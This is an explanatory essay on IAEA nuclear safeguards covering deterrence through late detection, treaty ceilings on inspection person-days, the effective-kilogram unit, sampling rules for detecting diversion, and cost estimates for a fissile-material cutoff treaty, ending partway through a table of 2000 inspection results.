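### Can late detection still deter?

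Late detection may still discourage a state from diverting material, because other governments can punish it after it has built the bomb. In its booklet, the IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state set on acquiring weapons would choose another route, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving would alarm other governments and might bring economic, political or even military consequences. Three months' notice of withdrawal would also give those governments far more warning than the theft of metal would, but they can't count on getting it. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with immediate effect.

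Deterrence also requires a penalty the state fears. The IAEA admitted that detection might mean little to a government that expected no effective sanctions. The Board can demand that a state correct a breach, report it to the Security Council, cut off assistance and suspend the state's membership rights. But the IAEA judged that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not worked very well. It expected the reactions of individual governments to matter most, and noted that governments are very reluctant to promise sanctions in advance.

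So deterrence partly answers Cochran. A government considering diversion has to weigh the years of isolation that could follow as well as the first few weeks. But other states may treat a country with a finished bomb more cautiously than one still making the parts. If a government expects this, it has a reason to work fast, and late detection weakens deterrence too.

Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* finds little evidence that the IAEA has prevented a diversion in time. But successful deterrence would be hard to see, because a government that decided against diverting plutonium would have no reason to announce it.

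Many governments in the 1980s saw inspectors mainly as external auditors, who confirm afterwards that a company's accounts are correct, rather than as a deterrent. Jennekens (1988), who was then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described this view in *IAEA safeguards*. Some governments took the analysis of how a state might cheat as an insult to their honesty. Jennekens defended that analysis but agreed that the IAEA should put assurance first. He argued that if inspectors verified rigorously that nobody had diverted material, any necessary deterrence would follow.

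Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that experts disagreed about what timeliness meant, how much of it the IAEA needed, and whether to put effort into detecting losses sooner or detecting smaller ones. With a fixed number of inspectors, the IAEA has to choose between these, because hours spent on repeated quick checks of a store can't be spent on careful measurement.

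Jennekens is right that honest states have more use for a thorough audit than for a fast one. But a state planning an abrupt diversion might accept that the annual audit would expose it if it could have a weapon by then. His argument also depends on the auditors seeing all the accounts. Three years after his article, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that the IAEA had been missing undeclared work.

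### Warning from the preparations

Larrimore also spent his career inside the IAEA's system, but he is closer to Cochran on this point. He thinks the main goal of safeguards should be to give the Board "early warning", so that governments have time to prevent a diversion or a breakout. He can cite Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards "with a view to preventing diversion". The 1972 template for safeguards agreements, however, mentions only detection and deterrence.

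Cochran finds that detecting a diversion of material would give too little warning. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built its plants and tested its weapon parts, which could take months or years. If inspectors discovered this work, governments could have a long warning even if the state planned to use plutonium metal. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, therefore proposed that timely detection cover undeclared nuclear activities as well as diversion.

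It is hard to set a deadline for finding something that the state has hidden. The IAEA can use the conversion time to work out how often to visit a known store of plutonium, but it can't schedule monthly visits to a site it doesn't know about. Larrimore asks what could determine how often to check for undeclared activities, and whether the IAEA would have a legal basis for such goals.

### What became of the fixed goals

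The IAEA has since made its published definitions more flexible. The chapter of its 2022 glossary that defines planning terms no longer lists the goals of one month, three months and one year. Under the Safeguards Criteria, each inspection goal must still include a timeliness component, and the IAEA still uses conversion times to determine how soon a diversion must be detected. For an inspection plan covering a whole state, it instead sets performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

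The IAEA has also redefined detection time. In 2001 the term meant the longest delay the agency would accept. In 2022 it became an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's route to weapon material, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the route. This is closer to what Cochran wanted, because it ties the deadline to the moment the state succeeds. Applied literally, however, the new definition leaves no time in the worst case. Each route ends with one SQ of metal, and a state that steals plutonium metal has that on the first day.

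Outsiders now find it harder to tell which deadlines inspectors are working to. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the IAEA's internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals for facilities and states, but its annual safeguards report no longer reflected them. Anyone could see that the old goals were too slow to guarantee a warning by comparing them with the conversion times.

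## How many days of inspection may the IAEA use?

The timeliness goals describe how often the IAEA would like to check each material, but a state doesn't have to admit inspectors that often. Each comprehensive safeguards agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may do in a year. The limit for a plant depends on its type, how much nuclear material it handles, and how close that material is to use in a weapon. The IAEA chose the SQs and timeliness goals itself and could change them, but the limits are part of agreements that states have signed.

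### The rules of the 1960s

The IAEA's first rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), already weighted inspection by material. They covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power, the material those reactors used or produced, and small research facilities. Material that the IAEA supplied was exempt from safeguards if the state's whole peaceful stock was small enough. The limits were 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and 200 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or fully enriched uranium. By today's values, the natural uranium and thorium limits each equal one SQ, while 200 grams of plutonium is a fortieth of one.

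A state with more than 200 grams but no more than 1 kg of these fissile materials got "nominal" safeguards. It sent the IAEA one routine report a year and had no routine inspections, though inspectors could still come if something unusual happened.

Above 1 kg, a table set the maximum number of routine inspections at each reactor. A reactor that used or could produce up to 5 kg a year could get at most one visit, and each further 5 kg allowed one more, up to six visits at 30 kg. The IAEA chose these frequencies to keep the standard deviation of the error in measuring a reactor's material between two visits within 200 grams.

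The IAEA later extended these rules to larger reactors and other kinds of plant. The reactor table in its 1968 document *The Agency's Safeguards System* went up to twelve visits a year at 60 "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. Above 60, inspectors had a right of access at all times. At reprocessing plants, they had this right from 5 effective kilograms of yearly throughput, and the IAEA expected to inspect continuously above 60. At plants that convert material or make fuel, inspectors also had to concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

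### The effective kilogram

The 1972 template for comprehensive agreements kept the same unit. To convert a quantity of nuclear material to effective kilograms, the IAEA multiplies its weight in kilograms by a factor:

- for plutonium, 1;
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction (so 4% is 0.04);
- for uranium below 1% but above 0.5%, which includes natural uranium, 0.0001;
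- for depleted uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, 0.00005.

Enrichment here means the combined share of uranium-235 and uranium-233, so a kilogram of pure uranium-233 counts as one effective kilogram.

Multiplying the weight of uranium by its enrichment gives the weight of fissile uranium in it. Multiplying by the enrichment again reduces the count to reflect how diluted the fissile uranium is. Doubling the enrichment of a given weight of uranium therefore quadruples its effective kilograms.

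| Material | Effective kilograms in 1 kg | Effective kilograms in one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 8 |
| Uranium at 90% | 0.81 | 22.5 |
| Uranium at 20% | 0.04 | 5 |
| Uranium at 19.75% | 0.039 | 14.8 |
| Uranium at 4% | 0.0016 | 3 |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below; thorium | 0.00005 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the IAEA's definitions. It would show the same number in every row if the two units weighted materials in the same way. The units differ most for uranium enriched to 90%. A kilogram of it counts for almost as much as a kilogram of plutonium in effective kilograms, but one SQ of it weighs more than three times as much as one SQ of plutonium.

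The effective kilogram changes smoothly across 20% enrichment, so a kilogram of uranium at 19.75% counts for nearly as much as a kilogram at 20%. This fits the physics better than the SQ, which changes threefold at 20%.

However, the unit reflects only the material's current state. Cochran's 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 15 effective kilograms. If a state enriched it further to 93.5%, the product would count as about 70 effective kilograms, even though it would contain slightly less uranium-235.

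### Why states wanted a ceiling

The rules of the 1960s applied to particular plants and shipments, but agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, describes the negotiations over the new agreements in *Safeguards*. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory text on safeguards. They feared that inspection would hold back their industries but not those of the nuclear-weapon states. Ungerer counted the limits on the amount of inspection among the text's guarantees against "undue interference".

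The limits were a large concession at some plants. A power reactor with 80 tonnes of 4% fuel holds 128 effective kilograms, so the 1968 rules would have given inspectors access at all times. Under the 1972 template, inspectors get at most 50 days of inspection a year.

Negotiators had little time to refine the numbers. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended many of the meetings, wrote in the same set of articles that a more thorough discussion might have changed the paragraphs on how often to inspect. The formulas therefore probably reflect a bargain between governments rather than an estimate of how long it takes to inspect a plant.

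### The formulas

The template measures effort in "man-days", now called person-days of inspection. One person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, so a one-hour visit counts as a full person-day. A person-year is 300 person-days.

A facility with no more than 5 effective kilograms may get only one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities, the IAEA sets the yearly maximum by one of three rules:

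- Reactors and sealed stores: one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days, for each facility.
- Other facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5%: 30 × √E person-days, with a minimum ceiling of 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days.
- All other facilities: one-third of a person-year plus 0.4 × E, or 100 + 0.4 × E person-days.

E is the greater of the facility's inventory and its annual throughput, measured in effective kilograms. Annual throughput is the amount of nuclear material that would leave the facility in a year if it ran at nominal capacity.

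The type of facility can matter more than the material. Inspectors may spend at most 50 person-days at a sealed store, even if it contains a tonne of plutonium, because they can check the seals instead of measuring the contents again. The limit is almost twenty times as high for a plant that processes the same amount as powder or liquid.

Fifty person-days is enough for the IAEA's monthly goal for plutonium, since it allows twelve visits by a team of four. It is not quite enough for the weekly deadline that Cochran wants for plutonium metal, because one inspector visiting a sealed store every week would use 52 person-days. To meet that deadline, the IAEA would have to replace some visits with cameras or persuade the state to accept a higher ceiling.

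### Three plants compared

A plant that handles 1,000 kg of separated plutonium a year has an E of 1,000, so its ceiling is 30 × √1,000, or about 949 person-days.

A second plant makes 500 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4%. Its E is 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms. Since the enrichment is below 5%, the ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 800, or 420 person-days.

A third plant processes 500 tonnes of natural uranium. This comes to 500,000 kg × 0.0001, or 50 effective kilograms, so the ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 120 person-days.

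| Plant | Effective kilograms | Ceiling in person-days | Person-days per tonne | Person-days per SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg of plutonium | 1,000 | 949 | 949 | 7.6 |
| 500 tonnes of uranium at 4% | 800 | 420 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 500 tonnes of natural uranium | 50 | 120 | 0.24 | 2.4 |

Per kilogram, inspectors may spend over 1,100 times as long on the plutonium as on the 4% uranium, and almost 4,000 times as long as on the natural uranium. The difference is much smaller in the last column, because an SQ of uranium weighs far more than an SQ of plutonium. For each bomb's worth of material, the plutonium plant can get about five times as much inspection as the fuel plant.

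The natural uranium plant can get more inspection per SQ than the fuel plant because the fixed allowance of 100 person-days is spread over only 50 SQs there, compared with about 267 at the fuel plant. If both plants grew, each extra SQ would add 1.2 person-days at the fuel plant and only 0.4 at the natural uranium plant.

### What the square root does

Under the square-root rule, a plant that handles four times as much plutonium can get twice as many inspection days. The 450-day minimum applies up to 225 kg, so a plant with 10 kg can get 45 person-days per kilogram. That figure falls to 2 at 225 kg and to 0.95 at 1,000 kg.

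The limit therefore depends on the number of plants as well as the amount of plutonium. Four plants that each handle 250 kg have a combined limit of about 1,897 person-days, twice that of one plant handling the whole tonne. A state that concentrates its plutonium work at one plant lowers the limit on its inspections, whether or not it intends to.

The template gives no reason for the square root, but it makes some sense as an allowance for economies of scale. Inspectors have to travel to a plant, check its records and test their instruments whatever the plant's size, and one inspector can watch a large flow of material pass a measuring point about as easily as a small one.

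Inspectors need to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium whatever the size of the plant, but measurement error grows with the plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year instead of 800 kg, the ceiling rises only from about 849 to 2,683 person-days. The loss is harder to find at the larger plant, and inspectors have about a third as much time for each kilogram. Raising the ceiling would only partly solve this, because adding inspectors does not make the instruments more accurate.

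The rule also limits continuous inspection. Keeping one inspector in a plant day and night takes three person-days every day, or 1,095 a year. The plutonium plant in the table is allowed almost 150 fewer. Only plants that handle more than about 1,330 kg of plutonium could have an inspector present at every hour of the year. The 1968 rules, by contrast, had envisaged continuous inspection at reprocessing plants from 60 kg. A plant that closes for part of the year would need fewer days.

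The ceiling for less dangerous material rises in a straight line, so it eventually overtakes the ceiling set by the square-root rule. This happens at about 5,100 effective kilograms, which is 5.1 tonnes of plutonium or some 3,200 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%. Above that amount, a plant with low-enriched uranium has a higher ceiling than a plant with the same number of effective kilograms of plutonium. There is no obvious safeguards reason for this, and it may result from the haste that Imai described.

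### The step at 5%

The number of effective kilograms rises smoothly with enrichment above 1%, but the ceiling on inspection jumps once a plant handles uranium enriched to more than 5%. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of fuel a year at 5% has 50 effective kilograms and a ceiling of 120 person-days. If it raised the enrichment to 5.1%, the ceiling would rise to 450 person-days.

This step matters for HALEU. A plant that makes 20 tonnes a year at 19.75% has about 780 effective kilograms, so the square-root rule limits inspection to about 838 person-days, seven times the limit for the same tonnage at 5%. The IAEA groups HALEU with natural uranium when it sets SQs and timeliness goals, but the 1972 template groups it with plutonium when it limits inspection at processing plants. The IAEA could therefore inspect these plants much more heavily without changing the agreements. A reactor that burns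 the fuel would still have a limit of 50 person-days.

The template uses the same 5% line to set how much notice inspectors must give before a routine inspection. The minimum is 24 hours at processing plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at sealed stores of these materials. At other facilities it is a week. The IAEA may also make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice.

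### From the ceiling to actual inspections

The formulas set only the maximum. Paragraph 78 of the template requires the IAEA to keep the number, length and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Even in the most demanding case, inspectors may do only what is needed to keep continuous knowledge of the material's flow and stock.

Paragraph 81 lists the factors that determine the actual effort within the ceiling. The IAEA has to consider:

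- the form of the material, including whether it is in bulk or in separate items, its chemical composition, how enriched it is and how accessible it is;
- the quality of the state's own accounting, including how promptly it reports, whether its figures agree with the inspectors' measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for;
- the state's nuclear industry, including how many plants it has and of what type, and whether inspectors can compare figures from different parts of it;
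- how far the state depends on nuclear trade with other countries, and what the IAEA verifies there;
- technical progress in safeguards, such as better statistical sampling.

Two plants with the same ceiling can therefore get very different amounts of inspection. A plant that keeps its plutonium in numbered, sealed containers gives inspectors less to do than one that keeps it as powder. Foreign trade can also save work, because inspectors can compare what one country reports sending with what another reports receiving.

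A state that keeps good accounts can receive less inspection, even though it is also the suspected diverter. A government planning to divert plutonium would have every reason to send neat reports on time, so good accounts are weak evidence of honesty. Under the template, the IAEA partly guards against this by checking whether the plant's operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system, and whether the state's figures match inspectors' own measurements. Good accounts also make a real loss easier to see, so inspectors can expect to achieve more in each day of inspection.

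None of the five factors concerns a government's intentions or its past conduct towards its neighbours. The template allows others, though, since it says only that the criteria "shall include" these five. The IAEA later gave more weight to other facts about each state. The IAEA (2014) told its members that this policy would give it no new rights and that it would continue to concentrate on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle.

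If routine inspections cannot settle a doubt, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. These inspections do not count towards the ceiling and can include places that routine inspectors may not enter, but the IAEA must first consult the state. A state can also ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors spend too much of their time at particular facilities.

The IAEA probably runs out of staff and money before it reaches most of its ceilings. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,500 days in the field in 2021. If those were all person-days of inspection, they would be only enough to reach the ceilings at about fifteen plants like the plutonium plant above, or at 290 reactors and sealed stores.

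The ceilings on inspection days would matter more if the IAEA tightened its goals. If it cut the SQ for plutonium by a factor of eight, as the NRDC proposed, inspectors would need to do much more work at the same plants, but the ceilings would stay the same. The IAEA can raise them only if the state agrees and the Board of Governors finds the change reasonable. Each state's agreement repeats the template's terms in a binding text. East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), printed the definition of the effective kilogram.

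The template also lets a state exempt a small stock from safeguards on request, including up to 1 kg of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. If the NRDC is right about how little plutonium a skilled designer needs, a state could exempt enough for one bomb.

Paragraph 81 gives no weights for its factors and no way to turn them into a number of visits. The IAEA had to work that out itself, and for many years it did so through the Safeguards Criteria.

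## How do the goals become visits and samples?

For each type of facility, the Safeguards Criteria set out which checks inspectors must make, how often, and on how much of the material. The IAEA uses them to plan the year's inspections and later to judge whether inspectors did enough. The IAEA has to coordinate some checks across a whole state, because a government could hide a theft at one plant by borrowing material from another during an inspection of the first.

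### The starting assumption

Under the Criteria, the IAEA assumes that any state might divert nuclear material. It also assumes that the state could make weapon parts, since inspectors at a declared store can't rule out a hidden workshop elsewhere. The IAEA relaxes this second assumption only for states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The IAEA's 1985 technical booklet, *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, compared this attitude to airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. It described verification as testing the hypothesis that a state has diverted something. If thorough checks find no support for that hypothesis, the IAEA concludes with high confidence that there was no diversion.

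Planners start by listing the ways a state could take material from a given type of plant and hide the loss. The state might replace fuel with dummies, falsify records or interfere with a camera. Each method should leave a trace, and planners choose a check that would find it. They do this for a typical plant of each type, then adapt the result to each actual plant.

Similar plants in different countries therefore get similar, though not always identical, inspections. In the 1980s the IAEA could spend fewer days in Japan and in the countries of Euratom, the European nuclear authority with its own inspectors, because it had special arrangements to cooperate with their accounting systems.

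### What inspectors must achieve

The inspection goal for each facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component covers the loss of an SQ between full stocktakings, whether fast or slow, while the timeliness component covers abrupt diversion. The quantity component also requires that inspectors can conclude that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the facility. This matters at reactors, where an operator could make plutonium by irradiating undeclared uranium while all the declared fuel remained accounted for.

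The IAEA considers a component fully attained only if inspectors have satisfied all the relevant Criteria and resolved every anomaly involving one SQ or more in time. An anomaly is an observation that might point to diversion or that stops inspectors from ruling it out, such as a broken seal, a locked door or a large gap in the records. Attainment is therefore mainly a record of completed work, and only indirect evidence that inspectors would catch a diversion.

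### A year at a plutonium store

Separated plutonium has a one-month timeliness goal, so a store needs about twelve visits a year. One of these is the annual inventory verification, for which the operator gives inspectors a list of every container and its location. The inspectors audit the records, work out how much plutonium should be there and check the containers against the list. Then they measure a random sample with radiation detectors to look for dummies, and seal containers, racks or whole rooms.

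At the other eleven visits, inspectors check the seals, look through the camera recordings and compare any movements with the operator's records. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unexplained, inspectors don't need to remeasure most of the plutonium.

Where material is hard to measure, the IAEA normally covers each plausible way out with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera. It chooses them so that a single fault or trick can't defeat both. This lets inspectors remeasure the material less often.

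The most useful published figures on inspection effort come from Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996) estimates the work a new treaty would require, based on typical IAEA experience with each type of facility. It allows 70 person-days a year for a sealed plutonium store and 120 for an unsealed one, compared with 12 and 24 for natural uranium.

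The 70 person-days exceed the 50 that the 1972 template allows at a sealed store. A new treaty could set a different limit, but under existing agreements inspectors would have to manage with fewer days, perhaps by relying more on cameras.

Seals help less when people keep moving the material, as they do in critical assemblies, research installations where scientists rearrange many small pieces of fuel to study how reactors behave. According to the 1985 booklet, inspecting a large one with plutonium or highly enriched uranium took 170–280 person-days a year.

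### A year at a light-water reactor

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, normally run on low-enriched uranium. Their spent fuel has the shorter timeliness goal, three months, so it sets the schedule. In 1985 a typical year looked like this:

| Visit | Main work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the annual verification | Check cameras and seals | 1 |
| Annual verification | Check fresh fuel, reactor core and spent fuel | 5–8 |
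| End of the annual verification | Check cameras and seals again | 1–2 |
| Three interim visits | Audit records, service cameras and review their film | 4–6 in total |

The IAEA put the usual total at about 14–16 person-days, against a ceiling of 50.

The annual verification has to fit the refuelling schedule. Every 12 to 18 months, the operator shuts the reactor down for about six weeks and replaces a fifth to a third of the fuel. Inspectors check the core before the operator closes the vessel, then seal the heavy shield above it so that nobody can open the reactor to remove fuel without disturbing the seal.

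Spent fuel goes into a deep pool of water, where it gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov light. Inspectors use the glow to tell real spent fuel from dummies. To take an assembly out of the pool, a thief would need a large, heavy container, which a camera can easily record. One assembly usually holds less than an SQ, so the thief would also have to take more than one.

Brookhaven's figure for the same type of reactor is only 9 person-days: 3 for the annual verification, 4 for the quarterly interim visits and 2 for checking shipments of spent fuel. The figure more than doubles, to 19, if the reactor also keeps fresh fuel containing plutonium, because inspectors have to check that fuel every month.

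### A year at a low-enriched fuel plant

A plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium may hold several hundred tonnes of it, in gas cylinders and as powder, pellets, rods and scrap. The timeliness goal is one year, so the annual verification can meet it. Inspectors come at other times mainly to check material entering and leaving the plant.

Before the annual verification, the operator stops production for a few days to label and list the stock. Inspectors divide the stock into groups of similar material and take a random sample from each. They weigh containers and use gamma-ray detectors to check enrichment without opening them. They also take powder and pellets for chemical analysis. They can seal a batch once they have checked it, so that the operator cannot present it again as something else. Finally, they compare the operator's figure for material unaccounted for with their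 own.

In 1985 this annual check took about 30 person-days, and up to eleven shorter visits took another 40. The total was usually 70–80 person-days, although a large plant could need 150–200. The booklet gives a ceiling of 280 for a plant processing 500 tonnes a year of fuel enriched to 3%.

Dougherty and colleagues arrived at a similar total of 80, but divided it differently, with 60 person-days for the annual verification and five visits of 4 person-days each to check the flow. Their figures for plants that use more dangerous material show where the extra effort goes:

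| Fuel plant | Annual verification | Interim visits | Checks on flow | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Plutonium, automated | 60 | 165 | 165 | 390 |
| Plutonium, older methods | 60 | 275 | 400 | 735 |

The annual verification takes 60 person-days at all three. Plutonium takes a lot of inspector time because inspectors have to return every month and, at an older plant, watch the material move during two shifts a day.

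### Where cameras replace inspectors

Cameras and seals save the most work where material stays still and has few ways out, as in a spent-fuel pool. In 1985 inspectors still had to collect the film, and the IAEA tried to time film changes to coincide with visits it needed to make anyway. By 2001 some cameras and sensors could send encrypted data to Vienna or a regional office, with a check that nobody had altered it. Software could also pick out images that showed movement, so inspectors didn't have to look through thousands in which nothing moved.

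Brookhaven cited an informal estimate that remote monitoring of this kind could save 8–20% of the IAEA's inspection effort. The saving would be useful but modest, partly because much of the work is at plants where plutonium is constantly moving.

At some reactors, visits alone are not enough, and the IAEA also needs monitoring equipment. Operators of the Canadian CANDU design replace fuel while the reactor is running, so inspectors can't routinely see the core. The fuel bundles are also small, and there are several possible ways to remove them. The IAEA therefore counts bundles automatically as they leave the reactor and follows their route with cameras and radiation monitors. A large CANDU plant still took about 40–50 person-days of inspection in 1985, reaching its ceiling, partly because the equipment needed so much maintenance.

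Surveillance can also fail. If the lights go out or someone breaks a seal by accident, inspectors may have to verify the affected material again. In 1985 this took 2–3 person-days at a light-water reactor and up to 30 at a CANDU plant. Inspectors also have to follow up suspicious pictures on site, because a camera can show that a container moved but not what was in it. Cameras can therefore replace many repeat visits, but only after inspectors have established what is there.

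### How many items to measure

Suppose a store holds N similar items, each with x kilograms of material. A state that wants a goal quantity of M kilograms has to empty M/x of them and leave dummies in their place. If inspectors measure n items at random, each dummy has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is approximately:

β = (1 − n/N)^(M/x)

Here β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors are willing to accept, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Solving for n gives the sampling rule:

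n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

If a facility holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four cans to divert one SQ, which is 8 kg. For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1 and the rule gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(2/8)), or 87.5, so inspectors must measure 88 cans.

Now suppose each of the 200 containers holds 2 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. One SQ is 75 kg, so the state needs the contents of 38 containers to get that much. If a detection probability of 50% is enough, the rule gives 200 × (1 − 0.5^(2/75)), or about 3.7, so inspectors need to measure only four containers.

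The 50% detection probability is only an illustration. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave two levels for planning samples, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". It also limited the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. The table gives the sample sizes for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%.

| 200 items, 2 kg in each | 90% detection | 50% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 88 | 32 | 11 |
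| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the gap between 88 and 4 containers comes from the SQ. Even if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detection for both materials, they would measure only 12 uranium containers, because a state would have to tamper with so many of them to divert one SQ.

The rule is slightly cautious, since an exact calculation for the plutonium gives 87 cans instead of 88. The rule also assumes that the instruments always detect a dummy, so inspectors with less reliable equipment would need a larger sample.

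For a given size of can, the sample is a fixed share of the stock, so inspectors must measure 44% of the plutonium cans whether the store has 200 or 2,000. Seals therefore matter a lot at a large store. Without seals, inspectors who wanted a 90% chance of detection at each monthly visit would have to make more than 1,000 measurements a year at a store with 200 cans.

Under the sampling rule, the NRDC's proposal to divide the SQ for plutonium by eight would also require inspectors to measure more cans. With an SQ of 1 kg, a single can would hold more than one SQ, so the state would need to replace only one can with a dummy. Inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 cans to have a 90% chance of finding it.

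### When only some of the material is missing

A state could take a little plutonium from each of many cans instead of emptying a few, which leaves more falsified cans but makes each one harder to recognise. Inspectors distinguish three levels of falsification: gross defects, where all or most of the material is missing; partial defects, where a substantial part remains; and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing.

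The same rule gives the sample for each level if x is the amount missing from each can. The examples below use the 200 plutonium cans, a goal of 8 kg and a detection probability of 90%.

| Missing from each can | Cans the state must falsify | Cans to measure | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg | 4 | 88 | Quick radiation test for dummies |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 | Radiation measurement of the amount |
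| 40 g | 200 | 3 | Accurate weighing and chemical analysis |

A quick test would probably not detect 40 g missing from a can, and chemical analysis of 88 cans would take far too long. But inspectors need the most accurate method on the fewest cans. They do not know which strategy a state might choose, so they use a quick test on many cans, a better measurement on some and laboratory analysis on a few.

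The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes attribute tests, which look for dummies and other obvious falsification, and variables tests, which measure the amount of material and its isotopic composition. Both have limits. For example, measuring three cans will not reliably reveal the missing 40 g if the error in the accurate method is larger than that.

The choice of M and β therefore affects cost as well as confidence. *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) tested this with a computer model of inspections at low-enriched fuel plants. The model varied seven inputs together, including the plant's size and the accuracy of the operator's and inspectors' measurements. Inspection cost depended most on how much material the plant processed, the goal quantity and the required detection probability.

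In the model, the chance of detection depended most on the inspectors' measurement accuracy, followed by the goal quantity and the amount processed. Better instruments can therefore make detection much more likely, and a stricter goal quickly adds inspection days. The model covered only one type of plant, but the IAEA was already using the underlying software for planning and evaluation.

### Adding up the days

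The effort for one facility is a simple sum. Fishbone and Sanborn (1994), in an earlier Brookhaven report also called *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, wrote it as:

yearly effort = annual verification + (interim visits × days per visit) + (flow checks × days per check)

For a large reprocessing plant, the annual verification takes 60 person-days, eleven interim visits take 25 each, and continuous checks on the flow take 600, for a total of 935. (The report's text gives 5 for each interim visit, but its table gives 25, which fits the total.) The total is close to the ceiling of 949 person-days for a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year, though this may be a coincidence.

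Most facilities get much less inspection than their ceilings allow. In 1982 the ceilings for everything under safeguards totaled about 43,000 person-days, and the IAEA and states had agreed on about a quarter of that.

The Brookhaven reports estimated the cost of a fissile-material cutoff treaty. President Clinton had proposed in September 1993 that states stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Most other states already accepted full safeguards, so the extra work would be in eight countries: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. In November 1996, Dougherty and colleagues published estimates for three versions of the treaty, using a database of about 875 facilities.

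| Scope of routine inspection | Person-days a year | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All peaceful nuclear activities, as in non-nuclear-weapon states, plus checks that military production reactors stay shut | 35,000 | $280 million |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and facilities that store or process the material produced after the treaty takes effect | 29,000 | $230 million |
| Broad declarations, but lighter inspections focused on production and on what happens to the new material | 10,000 | $80 million |

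The IAEA's safeguards department carried out about 8,200 person-days of inspection in 1993 on a budget of about $65 million. Even the lightest version would have more than doubled its work. The cost estimates are very rough because they multiply person-days by the department's average cost for one, about $8,000.

Under the broadest version, the 52 reprocessing plants made up 6% of the facilities but took 61% of the inspection effort. The 364 power and production reactors made up 42% of the facilities and took 11%. The second version saves so little because it leaves out most of the reactors but keeps the reprocessing plants. The third saves much more, mainly by cutting the effort at a large reprocessing plant from 935 person-days to 300.

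The totals depend heavily on which plants are running. Two years earlier, Fishbone and Sanborn estimated about 29,000, 23,000 and 8,300 person-days, from a list of some 650 facilities. Almost all the increase since then in the broadest version came from reprocessing plants. Dougherty and colleagues expected some of these plants to close before any treaty took effect, which would lower the estimate, but their database also lacked many small and military sites. The IAEA's study put a rigorous version at about 25,400 person-days.

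Two other assumptions could reduce the work. The IAEA might audit Euratom's inspections in France and Britain instead of repeating them, which Dougherty and colleagues thought could save about 15% of the total. Inspectors could also aim to detect more than one SQ, since another bomb's worth of plutonium would matter less in a country that already had an arsenal. In the store with 200 cans, raising the goal from 8 kg to 80 kg would cut the sample from 88 cans to 12.

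The estimates for routine inspection leave out searches for secret plants. Brookhaven calculated that three such searches a year in each of the eight countries, each with ten inspectors for twelve days, would add 2,880 person-days. That is less than a tenth of the effort in the broadest version, but it covers only visits to sites that someone already suspects. Dougherty and colleagues did not assess whether any of the three versions would be good enough to detect cheating.

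## Have inspections met the goals, and what do the goals miss?

In 2000 the IAEA assessed its own work at 276 facilities with direct-use material. It fully met the quantity component of its inspection goal at 88% of them and the timeliness component at 85%. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) takes these figures from the Safeguards Implementation Report, the IAEA staff's annual report to member states.

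### The scores and what became of them

The same report gave results for all the facilities under safeguards, including those with only indirect-use material:

| Type of facility, 2000 | Facilities | Quantity fully attained | Timeliness fully attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 158 | 155 |
| Reprocessing plants | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Enrichment plants | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversion and fuel plants | 38 | 34 | 38 |
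| Other | 119 | 109 | 105 |

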